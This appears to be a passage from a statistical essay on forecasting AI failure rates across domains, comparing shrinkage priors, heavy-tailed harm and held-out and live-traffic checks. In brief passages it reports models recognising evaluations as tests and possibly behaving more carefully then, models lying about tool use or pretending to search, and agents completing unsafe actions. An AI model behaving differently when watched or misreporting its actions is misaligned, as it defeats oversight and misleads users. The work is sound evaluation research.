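Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with a true overall success rate of 58.6%. The table gives the results for four suites of 100 to 1,000 tasks when the assessor knew the true traffic mix.

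| Method | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate beta-binomial models, uniform prior | 57.8% | 54.9%–60.6% |
| HiBayES | 57.5% | 54.6%–60.1% |
| HIP-LLM | 57.4%–58.2% | 54.5%–61.0% |

HIP-LLM's interval was slightly wider than the other two, and all three contained the true rate. One interval per method isn't enough to show how often each method's intervals would contain it. In a second test with ten times as much data, two of HIP-LLM's three ranges of medians lie entirely outside the matching 90% intervals. With the true traffic mix, for example, the medians run from 57.8% to 58.0%, but the interval starts at 58.3%. A median can't be below the 5th percentile of its own distribution, so some of these figures must be wrong.

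None of these experiments involved rare failures. The four real language models had failure rates between about 9% and 58% on the individual benchmarks, so the data could narrow the range considerably. Twenty suites with no failures might barely change it. Suppose an assessor considers only two possibilities: the model fails 0.01% of the time in every domain, or it fails 5% of the time in one domain in 50 and never in the rest. If the assessor gives the second a probability between 10% and 90%, the chance that the model has a 5% failure rate in a new domain is between 0.2% and 1.8%. Finding no failures in the twenty suites leaves this range almost unchanged, because that result was equally likely under both possibilities.

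The range can still support a decision. If a company's policy accepts a 2% chance that a new domain has a 5% failure rate, every prior in the set leads to approval. If the policy accepts only a 1% chance, the answer depends on the prior, and the company has a reason to test more domains or limit the release. A single prior would give a definite answer in the second case, but the assessor's choice of prior would determine it.

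Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest using the least favourable central estimate for cautious decisions. This works only if the assessor can defend the limits of the set of priors. With a wide enough set, the assessor would reject every model, and with a narrow enough one, they could approve almost any model with no recorded failures. Fixing the set before testing, and publishing the reasons for its limits, would make it harder to adjust the priors to get a preferred decision.

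## When a few domains fail far more than the rest

Fixing a set of priors in advance matters most when a few extreme cases could account for much of the risk. This can happen in two ways that need different treatment.

Failure rates can have a heavy tail, with a small share of domains failing far more often than the others. Suppose a model fails on 1% of inputs in 99 domains out of 100 and on 50% in the last one. If all domains get equal use, the average failure rate is 1.5%, and a third of all failures come from the one bad domain. An evaluator who tests ten domains chosen at random will miss the bad one 90% of the time and then estimate an average of about 1%.

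The harm done by each failure can also have a heavy tail. Suppose a typical failure costs a user $10, but one failure in 10,000 costs $1 million. The rare failure adds $100 to the average cost per failure, ten times as much as all the others combined, and an evaluator who has recorded 80 failures will almost certainly not have seen one that expensive. Because a failure rate can't exceed 100%, one rare domain can add only a limited amount to the average rate, but the harm from one rare failure has no fixed maximum.

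### The ten suites with and without the worst one

In the ten-suite example, suite 10 had 31 failures in 200 prompts, and no other suite had more than ten. Removing suite 10 changes the analysis of all the other suites.

| | With suite 10 | Without suite 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pooled mean | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Shrinkage factor B | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Estimate for suite 1 (2 failures) | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Estimate for suite 9 (10 failures) | 4.8% | 3.5% |
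| 95% predictive interval for a new domain | 0%–13.5% | 1.2%–4.5% |

Including suite 10 makes the estimated between-domain variance A so large that the analysis barely pools the other nine suites, although it would pool them heavily if suite 10 were left out. Suite 9's estimate therefore depends on whether suite 10 is in the data, even though suite 9's domain is the same either way.

Dropping suite 10 restores the pooling but removes the only evidence that a domain can fail this often. The model fitted to the other nine suites gives a new suite about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a result as bad as suite 10's, even though one of the ten suites tested had such a result. If suite 10's count came from a broken grader, the evaluator should fix the grader and rerun the suite. If the failures are real, the forecast has to allow for more domains like it.

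Keeping suite 10 under a normal prior can also worsen the estimate for its own domain, as Efron and Morris warned. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, a review of empirical Bayes methods in economics, work out when shrinkage raises the expected squared error for a single case. It does so when the true value is more than

√(2 + V/A)

standard deviations from the mean. For the ten suites this is about 1.5 standard deviations, and suite 10's result is 2.8 away. The limited-translation rule caps the damage for such a domain, but it leaves the other nine with almost no pooling.

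### How the tail of the prior changes the shrinkage

Both problems arise because a normal prior has only one width, which has to fit the nine similar domains as well as the extreme one. It also shrinks every result from suites of equal size by the same fraction, however extreme the result.

A Student-t prior makes extreme domains more likely than a normal prior does. The t-distribution is also bell-shaped, but its degrees of freedom, ν, control how quickly its tails fall away. Far from the centre, the chance of exceeding a distance d falls roughly in proportion to 1/dᵛ. With two degrees of freedom, about one domain in 53 lies more than five scale units above the centre, compared with about one in 3.5 million under a normal distribution. As ν grows, the t-distribution approaches the normal.

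Tweedie's formula shows what this does to an estimate. If the sampling error is normal,

estimate of μᵢ = zᵢ + V × (slope of log f at zᵢ),

where zᵢ is the suite's result on the arcsine scale and f is the density of observed results across domains, including their sampling error. When f is normal, the slope is −(zᵢ − m)/(V + A), and the formula reduces to ordinary shrinkage toward the pooled mean m. The further out a result is, the harder the prior pulls it. When f has the tail of a t-distribution, the slope far from the centre is roughly −(ν + 1)/(zᵢ − m), so the pull gets weaker with distance. For suite 10 and two degrees of freedom, the pull is about 0.03 on the arcsine scale, half the 0.06 of the normal prior.

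When a domain's observed failure rate is extreme, a normal prior makes a true value that extreme so improbable that we attribute part of the result to sampling error. A t prior allows for rare extreme domains, so a very large sampling error becomes the less likely explanation.

### Evidence from online experiments

The best evidence for choosing between these priors comes from technology companies, which run thousands of randomised tests of small product changes. Each test gives a noisy estimate of one change's effect, just as each suite gives a noisy estimate of one domain's failure rate.

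In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analysed 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine, with an average of about 20 million users each. They fitted a t prior to the true effects on each of six measures of performance. For the four short-run measures, the estimated degrees of freedom were between 0.84 and 1.32. A t-distribution has no finite variance at two degrees of freedom or fewer, so these measures had no finite A to estimate. A sample variance from such data mostly reflects the largest effects in the sample. The two long-run measures had estimates near 4, which implies thinner tails and a finite variance.

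In a later overview, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, compared a t prior with 1.31 degrees of freedom to a normal prior that roughly matched the mean and variance of the Bing data. The normal prior keeps about 40% of every estimate. The thresholds they report for adopting a change show how far off that is if the t prior is right:

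| Observed gain, in standard errors | Observed gain | Estimate with t prior | Estimate with matched normal prior |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.39 | 0.054% | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 3.61 | 0.081% | 0.050% | 0.031% |

The normal prior doubles the estimated effect of the fairly ordinary result and understates the extreme one by more than a third. No single change to the prior's width could correct both errors.

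These figures assume that the t prior is correct. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, provide a more direct test. They took 167 experiments at Meta that the company had later repeated on new samples, and checked estimates from the first run against the second. Normal shrinkage reduced the mean absolute error by 12% compared with the raw estimates. A method based on a prior close to a t with one degree of freedom reduced it by 21%. That method gives each experiment its own prior variance,

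((zᵢ − m)² + τ)/4,

where τ is a common variance estimated from past experiments, so a result far from the centre gets a wide prior and little shrinkage. In their simulations, normal shrinkage did worse than no shrinkage at all when the true effects had fat enough tails.

This evidence shows that a normal prior can fail badly on real data and that analysts with thousands of cases can detect the failure, but it doesn't show that AI failure rates have fat tails.

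### The ten suites under four priors

The next table applies t priors to the ten suites. Each prior is centred on the mean of the other nine suites, with its width chosen by maximum likelihood. The last two columns leave out the uncertainty in the fitted centre and width, so the normal prior's upper limit is 11.0% here instead of 13.5%. Values beyond the ends of the arcsine scale count as 0% or 100%.

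| Prior | Suite 9 | Suite 10 | Upper end of 95% range, new domain | Chance that a new domain fails more than half the time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 4.8% | 13.5% | 11.0% | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 4.0% | 13.7% | 7.7% | About 1 in 15,000 |
| t, 2 degrees of freedom | 3.7% | 14.3% | 7.4% | About 1 in 1,100 |
| t, 1 degree of freedom | 3.3% | 14.7% | 9.5% | About 1 in 160 |

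For the tested domains, the t priors largely solve the problem. Suite 9's estimate is close to the 3.5% it would get if the evaluator dropped suite 10, and suite 10's estimate is only slightly below its observed 15.5%. The choice of degrees of freedom changes neither estimate by more than about a percentage point.

The forecast for a new domain is less reassuring, because the t priors give more probability to very high failure rates. Their 95% range is narrower, since they can accommodate suite 10 as a rare extreme without widening the whole distribution, but the extra risk lies above that range. With one degree of freedom, domains that fail more than half the time would account for about 15% of all failures if all domains were used equally, although no suite has come near such a rate.

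A meta-analysis of 58 studies shows the same narrowing. Panagiotopoulou, Behboodi and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of using different random-effects models in meta-analysis*, compared the cognitive test scores of children born very preterm with those of children born at term. The 95% interval for a new study's effect ran from −1.65 to −0.15 standard deviations under a normal prior and from −1.48 to −0.27 under a t prior, while the estimated mean and between-study variance hardly changed. An evaluator who compares only 95% intervals could conclude that the fat-tailed t prior is more optimistic, so it is better to compare the chance of exceeding a stated high failure rate.

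### Estimating the shape from the data

Tweedie's formula uses only the density of the observed results, so it may appeal to an evaluator who would rather not assume a shape for the prior. *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2014) describes the usual procedure, which fits a smooth curve to the observed results and takes the slope of its logarithm. Estimating that slope near suite 10 requires several results there, but suite 10's is the only one. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) recommends the formula for problems with thousands of parameters.

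Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimates the prior instead. Out of all possible distributions G, it chooses the one that makes the observed results most probable, by maximising

log f_G(z₁) + … + log f_G(zₖ),

where f_G(z) is the density of a result z when true values come from G. In practice, software divides the range of true values into a fine grid and finds the best weight for each point. The solution is always a set of separate points, at most one per suite, and none of them lies outside the range of the observed results.

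For the ten suites, the method would place about a tenth of the prior almost exactly at suite 10's observed rate and the rest among the rates of the other nine. Suite 10's estimate would stay at 15.5%, and the other nine would be pooled with one another, both of which are reasonable. But the forecast would give a new domain a 10% chance of failing 15.5% of the time and no chance of failing more often. Azevedo and colleagues rejected the method for Bing because a finite set of points never has a fat tail, even if the true distribution does.

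Hull and Kolesár explain why the method can work well for tested domains but badly for untested ones. Very different priors can produce nearly the same distribution of noisy results. The shrunk estimates depend on the prior only through that distribution, so using the wrong one of these priors changes them little. The prior is much harder to recover, because the error of any nonparametric estimate of it falls only as a power of 1/log k, where k is the number of domains. If the error were proportional to 1/log k, halving it from its level at 50 domains would take 2,500 domains. Having few trials in each domain limits the estimate further.

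A smoothed estimate still needs an assumption about the tail. *Empirical Bayes Estimation and Inference via Smooth Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood* (2026) proves that a smoothed version recovers a broad class of priors, but the proof requires tails that fall at least exponentially fast, which excludes every t-distribution.

### Why 10 to 50 domains can't settle the tail

The ten suites contain some evidence against a normal prior, because the three t priors make the results about 3 to 10 times as probable as the best normal prior does. However, all of that evidence comes from suite 10, and two distinct groups of domains would explain it as well as one fat-tailed population. The suites also barely distinguish the t priors from one another, since the likelihoods of those priors differ only by a factor of about three. Yet the probabilities the t priors give for a domain failing more than half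 the time differ almost a hundredfold.

We would learn even less about the tail from a set of suites with no outlier. Suppose true rates follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. About 1.5% of domains then lie more than five scale units from the centre, compared with fewer than one in a million under a normal distribution of the same scale. Those domains would be the clearest evidence of the tail, but 86% of ten-suite samples and 46% of fifty-suite samples contain none of them. The remaining domains could pass for draws from a slightly wider normal distribution, especially once sampling error is added.

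Formal tests are a weak safeguard against non-normal effects. *Heterogeneity estimation in meta-analysis of standardized mean differences* warns that these tests may have too little power to detect such effects. In one of its examples, a meta-analysis with strongly non-normal effects, the choice among 45 estimators of the between-study variance changed the width of the prediction interval more than twelvefold.

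An evaluator with this many domains should therefore report the forecast under both a normal and a fat-tailed prior. In *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random-effects normality assumption*, Panagiotopoulou, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models in simulations. They recommend starting with the normal model and using the alternatives as a sensitivity analysis when the data look non-normal. That advice suits estimates of a mean, where they found only small differences in bias. For a new domain, the evaluator should report both forecasts even when the data look normal, because a small sample from a fat-tailed population usually looks normal too.

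Suppose a company will release a model only if the chance that it fails more than half the time in a new domain is below 1 in 1,000. Based on the ten suites, the model meets that standard under the normal prior and the t prior with four degrees of freedom, only just meets it with two degrees of freedom, and misses it with one. The release decision depends on an assumption about the prior that can't be checked with only ten suites.

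### When failures differ in harm

Pass/fail scoring treats every failure as equal. To estimate harm, the evaluator needs a third quantity besides the traffic mix and the failure rates:

expected harm per use = w₁θ₁h₁ + … + wₖθₖhₖ,

where hᵢ is the average harm per failure in domain i and the other terms are those of the average failure rate in use. The domain with the most failures may not matter most. If a failure in suite 1's domain does 100 times as much harm as one in suite 10's, suite 1's domain causes more harm per use, even though its observed failure rate is 1.0% against 15.5%. Suite 1's shrunk estimate is then the important one, and dropping suite 10 raises it by half, from 1.2% to 1.9%.

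The averages hᵢ may be harder to estimate than the failure rates. A simple model for heavy-tailed harm is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a failure does more harm than x is

(x₀/x)^α for x above x₀,

where x₀ is the smallest harm and α is the tail index. A lower α means a heavier tail. The average harm is αx₀/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

Even a finite average may depend mostly on failures that nobody has seen. The ten suites recorded 80 failures. If α is 1.2, the most harmful 1 in 80 of all failures account for 48% of expected harm. The share is 11% if α is 2, and 7% if harm follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. With α at 1.2, the average harm of 80 failures will usually be too low because the sample includes too few of the worst ones.

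The evaluator can't estimate α well from so few failures either. Suppose the estimate from the five most harmful failures is 2. Even if the tail follows the Pareto formula exactly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 4.1, which allows for both an infinite average and a fairly thin tail. Azevedo and colleagues ran into this problem with far more data. One Bing measure had an estimated α of 0.84, which implies that the average effect doesn't exist, and they note that they can't draw a recommendation from their theory in that case.

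Real harm has a maximum, since there is only so much money to lose and only so many people to hurt. But when α is below 1, the average depends largely on the assumed maximum. With an α of 0.8 and a minimum harm of $1, the average is $59 if losses stop at $1 million and $248 if they stop at $1 billion. The average isn't a usable summary when it depends this much on a maximum the evaluator had to guess, or when one observed failure accounts for most of it. The average of the worst 1% of failures, a common measure of financial risk, has the same problem.

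The rate of failures above a stated severity is more stable, because it exists however heavy the tail is. For example, the evaluator can count only failures that would cost more than $1 million and analyse their rate like any other failure rate. If none of the 2,000 prompts produced one, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 0.15% of uses, provided the prompts are independent and real use has the same mix of domains as the test. For new domains, the forecast still depends on the choice of prior, as it does for any rare failure.

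Quantiles also avoid the problem, within the range of the data. With 80 failures, the evaluator can roughly estimate the level of harm that one failure in 20 exceeds, because about four of the 80 exceed it. Estimating the level that one failure in 1,000 exceeds would require extrapolating beyond the data.

If a decision requires a single average, the evaluator can count any harm above a cap as equal to the cap. A $1 million cap guarantees that the average exists, but it treats a $1 billion loss as a $1 million one. The evaluator should therefore report the chance of exceeding the cap separately, with the upper limit from testing, and let the people responsible for the release decide how much weight to give it.

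## Checking predictions on held-out domains and live traffic

An evaluator can use the ten suites to test a forecasting method, even though ten are too few to determine the shape of the prior. The evaluator hides one tested domain, forecasts its failures from the other nine and compares the forecast with the hidden result. After release, the evaluator can also compare forecasts with failures in live traffic.

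### Leaving out one domain at a time

The test has four steps, which the evaluator repeats for every domain:

1. Remove every result from one domain.
2. Refit everything on the remaining suites, including the pooled mean, the between-domain variance A and any regression.
3. Forecast how many failures the hidden suite recorded.
4. Score the forecast against the actual count.

Refitting without the held-out domain has to include redoing the analyst's choices as well as re-estimating the parameters. If someone picked a regression feature after looking at all ten suites, the held-out domain has already influenced its own forecast.

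The usual measure is the log score. Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, define it as the sum

log p(y₁ | D₋₁) + … + log p(yₖ | D₋ₖ),

where yᵢ is the result in domain i and D₋ᵢ is all the data except that domain's. Higher is better. A forecast loses points for being vague and loses many more for being confidently wrong. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, explain that the remaining data carry no information about the hidden group's own parameters beyond what the population distribution implies. The test therefore puts the evaluator in the same position as with a new domain.

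The next table shows the test results for the ten-suite example on the arcsine scale. It compares the two-level normal model with complete pooling, which assumes that all domains share one rate. The scores can be positive because they are logarithms of densities, which can exceed 1.

| Forecast | Suites 1–9 | Suite 10 | Total log score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-level model | 5.0 | −5.5 | −0.5 |
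| Complete pooling | 7.1 | −19.6 | −12.4 |

The two-level model scores much better overall, but only because of suite 10. On the other nine suites, complete pooling does better. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) points out that joint predictions of this kind give only one log score per group, so ten suites give ten scores no matter how many prompts they contain.

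Interval coverage is easier to interpret but just as noisy. For suites 1 to 9, the two-level model's 95% intervals run from 0 to about 16% and all contain the observed rate. For suite 10, the interval fitted to the other nine suites ends at 6.6%, far below the observed 15.5%. Nine out of ten is weak evidence that the intervals achieve 95% coverage, because a method whose intervals cover only 80% of domains would contain the observed rate in nine or ten suites about 38% of the time, if the results were independent.

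The third measure is the error as a ratio, the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast. For suite 1, the forecast of 3.8% is only 2.8 percentage points above the observed 1.0%, but it is almost four times as high. For suite 10, the forecast of 2.6% is a sixth of the observed rate. Ratios suit rare failures better than percentage points, although a suite with no failures again needs a small correction.

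Refitting the model ten times takes little compute, but common software avoids it by reweighting the fit to the full data. Riha and colleagues found that this shortcut is often unreliable when a whole group is left out. Even refitting can mislead when the held-out suite is an outlier. A program that simulates new domains from suites 1 to 9 will almost never draw a failure rate near 15%, so its score for suite 10 depends on a handful of draws. Averaging over the domain's possible rates exactly, instead of by simulation, avoids this problem, and the beta-binomial model has a formula for that average.

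### Simple forecasts to beat

A prediction's score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Three obvious baselines are the pooled mean of the other domains, the rate in the most similar tested domain, and the previous model's rate in the same domain. The evaluator should choose the most similar domain before seeing the results. The evaluator can calculate an interval for a baseline from that baseline's errors on other domains, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos did for the benchmark scores they predicted.

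The pooled mean can be a very weak baseline. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often open-weight models complied with harmful requests in seven domains. The rate was 14.7% for human trafficking and 85.7% for surveillance. The pooled mean forecasts the same rate for every domain, so it must be wrong by at least 35 points on one of those two. A rough idea of which requests models refuse would be enough to beat it.

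The previous model's failure rate, if measured, is often the strongest of the three because it already reflects how hard the domain is.

### Families of domains and random prompts

If the suites include near-duplicates, leaving out one at a time is too easy a test. With separate suites for Python, JavaScript and C++, the two left in the data will predict the third well, but that is little evidence of how well the method would predict failure rates on tax advice. The evaluator should also leave out whole families of related domains. Smola's benchmark predictions lost more than half of their explanatory power on the most varied table when a whole group was missing.

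Leaving out random prompts is a much weaker test than leaving out whole domains. Suppose the evaluator hides 20 of the 200 prompts in every suite. The forecast for each domain can then use the other 180 prompts from that domain, and its standard error on the arcsine scale is about 0.07, compared with 0.165 for a new domain. More prompts would shrink the first error but barely change the second. A good result on hidden prompts shows that the suites are large enough to measure their own domains, but it provides no evidence about any other domain.

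*Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) uses pupils' grades as an example. A model can predict the grade of an unseen pupil in a known class, or of a pupil in an unseen class, school or region. Leaving out one pupil at a time tests only the first task, which the paper describes as closer to interpolation than to prediction.

An extreme example comes from tests of agents that operate computers. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a leading model's successful clicks and keystrokes, then replayed them with a one-megabyte script that didn't use any information from the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark where each task always starts from the same state, the script succeeded 71.1% of the time and the model 70.6%. On a benchmark that varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the script succeeded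 6.9% of the time and the model 45.7%. Holding out random attempts at the OSWorld tasks would have made the script look both capable and predictable.

D'Oro and colleagues also developed confidence intervals based on resampling tasks and configurations within each app. They kept the set of 15 apps fixed, so the intervals don't describe performance on other apps.

### Errors that every suite shares

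Leaving out domains can't reveal a bias that affects all the suites equally. Suppose every suite understates its domain's failure rate by 0.1 on the arcsine scale. Each forecast is 0.1 too low, but so is each held-out result, so the two errors cancel and every score is the same as it would have been without the bias.

Models that recognise tests could produce such a bias. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in every kind of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of those from live traffic. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, all the suites will underestimate its failure rate in real use, even though they would still predict one another well.

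Holding out a domain also only checks predictions for domains that somebody chose to test. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, every model completed unsafe actions more often on tasks that spanned several working environments than in any single environment. Claude Opus 4.6's rate was 6% on these tasks, compared with 2% to 5% in single environments, and Mistral Large 3's was 64%, compared with 54% to 61%. The mix of scenarios and attacks also differed, so combining environments may not be the cause. But an evaluator with only single-environment suites could hold out each one in turn without discovering that unsafe actions were more common on the multi-environment tasks.

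### Fifteen languages, each left out in turn

The best test of this kind on language models uses school mathematics. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 question templates and had native speakers check translations into 15 languages. They filled each template with 20 sets of names and numbers, giving 2,000 questions per language. The problems match across languages, so differences in scores don't come from one language having harder mathematics.

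The study covered 35 open-weight models, 11 of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 46 versions in all. A mixed model predicted the log-odds of a correct answer from features of the language and the AI model. The language features included the number of web pages in the language and how much its grammar differs from English grammar. Random effects accounted for the remaining differences between model families, models, templates, languages and pairings of model and language, which makes this regression shrinkage with several levels.

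Each test removed one language, refitted the statistical model and predicted every AI model's accuracy in that language. The random effects for the language and its pairings were set to zero because they couldn't be known in advance. The average error was 6.0 percentage points for each AI model's accuracy in a language and 3.2 points for a language's average accuracy over all the AI models. These errors are 39% and 63% smaller than those of a baseline that used accuracy in the other languages, which implies baseline errors of about 9.8 and 8.6 points.

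They then added a few templates from the missing language.

| Templates from the target language | Questions per model | Error for one model | Error for the language average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 20 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 40 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 100 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 200 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Using ten templates reduced the forecast error for one model by almost a third, but using only one or two made the forecast worse than using none. More data shouldn't hurt if the analysis gives it the right weight. An estimate of a model's accuracy from ten templates alone has a standard error of 7.3 points, which implies a typical error of about 5.8. Combining this estimate with an independent forecast that is off by 6.0 points should give an error near 4.2, as it did. Likewise, using one template should have given an error just under 6.

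The likely explanation is that the analysis shrank the estimates from small samples too little. A template can be unusually hard in one language, perhaps because of its wording. When Enevoldsen and colleagues added a term for this, its standard deviation was 0.92 in log-odds, more than three times the 0.27 for languages. Their main model leaves the term out, so it treats 20 versions of one awkward problem as 20 independent pieces of evidence about the language. Correlated prompts in a test suite cause the same mistake.

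### Average difficulty and one model's weakness

The language features explained 92% of the variation in how hard languages are for models in general. They explained only 23% of the variation in how far a particular model departs from that pattern on a particular language, after accounting for the model's overall ability. The second figure was 16% in a different version of the statistical model.

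The largest misses were of the second kind. Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, scored 23% in English, its worst language, against a forecast of 75% based on its size and the language's features. Several large models also fell far below their forecasts in Estonian. Olmo 3.1 32B, for example, scored 96% in English and 19% in Estonian. Answers in the wrong format counted as wrong, so some low scores may reflect formatting as well as arithmetic.

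An evaluator usually has to decide about one model, so the weaker result is the relevant one. Knowing that a domain is hard for most models improves the forecast, but it doesn't show whether this model has an unusual weakness there. As with BenchPress, the average error is also too large for the forecast to be useful at failure rates near 2%.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) reports how often six models' tool calls were safe in each of six domains. If we use its published rates to predict each model's rate in a domain from that model's average in the other five, the mean error is 17 percentage points. Adjusting for how the other five models did in the target domain reduces the error to 8 points. The largest remaining error is for GPT-5.2 in software operations, where the adjusted prediction is a safe rate of about 6% and the actual rate was 38%. The paper concludes that all six models share one order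 of domain difficulty, but its own figures contradict this, since software operations was the second-hardest domain on average and the third-easiest for GPT-5.2.

The weakness can also depend on the model's size. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models the same 12 medical questions in English and Hausa, a language spoken widely in northern Nigeria. Graders gave 2 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a harmful one. The five small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the one frontier model averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B both scored 1.83 in English, but scored 0.67 and −0.33 in Hausa. The sample is tiny, but a forecast based on English scores would have treated those two models as equally safe.

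### From test suites to live traffic

Live traffic can reveal errors common to every test suite. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with the behaviour of four GPT-5-series models after release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, fabricated facts and lying about tool use.

Their main method, deployment simulation, starts with real conversations from the previous model. It cuts each one off after a user's message, and the new model writes the next reply. An AI grader labels these replies to produce the forecast. After release, the same grader labels replies from live traffic to check how good the forecast was.

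They compared this with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Failure rates on these prompts are far higher than in live use. For example, GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the prompts about hate, almost 150 times the 0.039% of live replies in which it produced hateful content.

To turn a suite rate x into a forecast of the live rate q, the researchers fitted a line on the log scale for each category:

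log q = α log x + β.

If α is 1, the live rate is a fixed fraction of the suite rate. If α is 0.5, a fourfold rise in the suite rate predicts only a doubling of the live rate. Each line's α and β were estimated from only three earlier models, so both were very uncertain.

The simplest prediction to check is whether a new model will misbehave more or less than the last one. Only 13 rates changed at least 1.5-fold. Simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them (92%) and the Challenging Prompts suites for seven (54%). Three of the suites' six errors were ties in which neither model had failed any extremism prompt, so the suite predicted no direction. Without those three cases, simulation was right in nine of ten and the suites in seven of ten. The 1.5-fold cutoff depends on the live rates, so an evaluator can't know before release which forecasts belong in the more accurate group.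 Over all 27 cases, simulation was right in 20 and the suites in 16.

The next table shows forecasts of the actual rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. Challenging Prompts covered only some of the categories.

| Behaviour | Live rate | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Calibrated suite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
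| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | – |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | – |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | – |

Simulation had a better log score than the calibrated suites in six of nine categories. The suites' forecast for non-violent wrongdoing was 16 times too low because GPT-5.4 had failed none of the suites' prompts in that category, and a calibration line cannot recover a rate from a suite with no failures.

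Simulation did not beat the previous model's rate overall. It had the better log score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The median error was about 1.5-fold for both. Simulation was closer in three of the nine categories where rates changed by less than 1.5-fold, and in eight of the 11 where they changed more. Using the previous model's rate means assuming no change, which is hard to beat when rates change little but can't predict larger changes.

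The overall comparison also depends heavily on a few categories, and a single one can decide which method wins, as with suite 10. Simulation forecast fabricated facts poorly, and its deficit there was larger than its overall deficit, so leaving out that category would have reversed the result.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulated tools and settings differed from those in live use. When the researchers removed this source of error by comparing simulations with each other, the largest remaining error was about 2.5-fold. The problem is therefore partly an engineering one, but an evaluator relying on the forecast before release could not have known how large the error was.

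This study tests how well different kinds of test data represent live use. It doesn't test shrinkage, because the researchers forecast each category separately, without pooling the results. The categories are kinds of failure, each measured across all uses of ChatGPT, so the results also don't show how failure rates vary between domains. An evaluator could use shrinkage to stabilise the nine calibration lines, but would have to test whether that works.

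Few outside evaluators have access to recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The WildChat simulation predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, only a little above the 50% expected by chance.

### Thresholds set on other questions

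Some systems decline to answer when an uncertainty score exceeds a cutoff. The developer chooses the cutoff, aiming to keep the error rate among answered questions below a limit. This choice also relies on a prediction that the error rate will stay below the limit on future questions, which can be wrong for a new set.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using three small open models and an error limit of 10%. They set cutoffs on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and applied them to the science questions of ARC Challenge. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 29% of the ARC questions, compared with 70% when they set the cutoff on ARC itself. The other two models answered none. The MMLU-Pro cutoffs were too strict for ARC, which can make a system useless but not dangerous.

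Other changes pushed the error rate above the limit. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, the cutoff set with the ordinary prompt gave an error rate of 20%, twice the limit. Resetting the cutoff on examples with the new prompt lowered the rate to 7%, but the model then answered only 36% of questions instead of 67%. In another test, they raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half, and the error rate with the old cutoff exceeded the limit in 47% of trials.

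They also report that no cutoff transferred between two sets of open-ended trivia questions, NQ Open and TriviaQA. But the models answered nothing even when the cutoff came from 500 examples of the target set. This suggests that the models couldn't meet the limit on those questions at all, so the result isn't evidence about transfer.

A modest sample from the target set was enough to repair the cutoff for Llama on ARC.

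| ARC examples | Share answered, cutoff from ARC only | Share answered, both sets combined |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 0% | 33% |
| 50 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 56% | 36% |
| 250 | 68% | 39% |
| 500 | 70% | 42% |

With 25 examples, the upper limit on the error rate is 11% even if there are no errors, so no cutoff can qualify. Qualifying requires at least 29 examples. With 100 or more, using the ARC sample alone worked much better than combining it with the old data. Merging the two sets is complete pooling, so the large old set outweighs the new one however different they are. Partial pooling would give the old data less weight as evidence of a difference accumulated.

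### Where to spend the next 200 prompts

An evaluator with a limited budget can add prompts to the old suites, build suites in more domains, or test the target domain itself. On the arcsine scale, n independent prompts from the target domain reduce the variance of the forecast from P to

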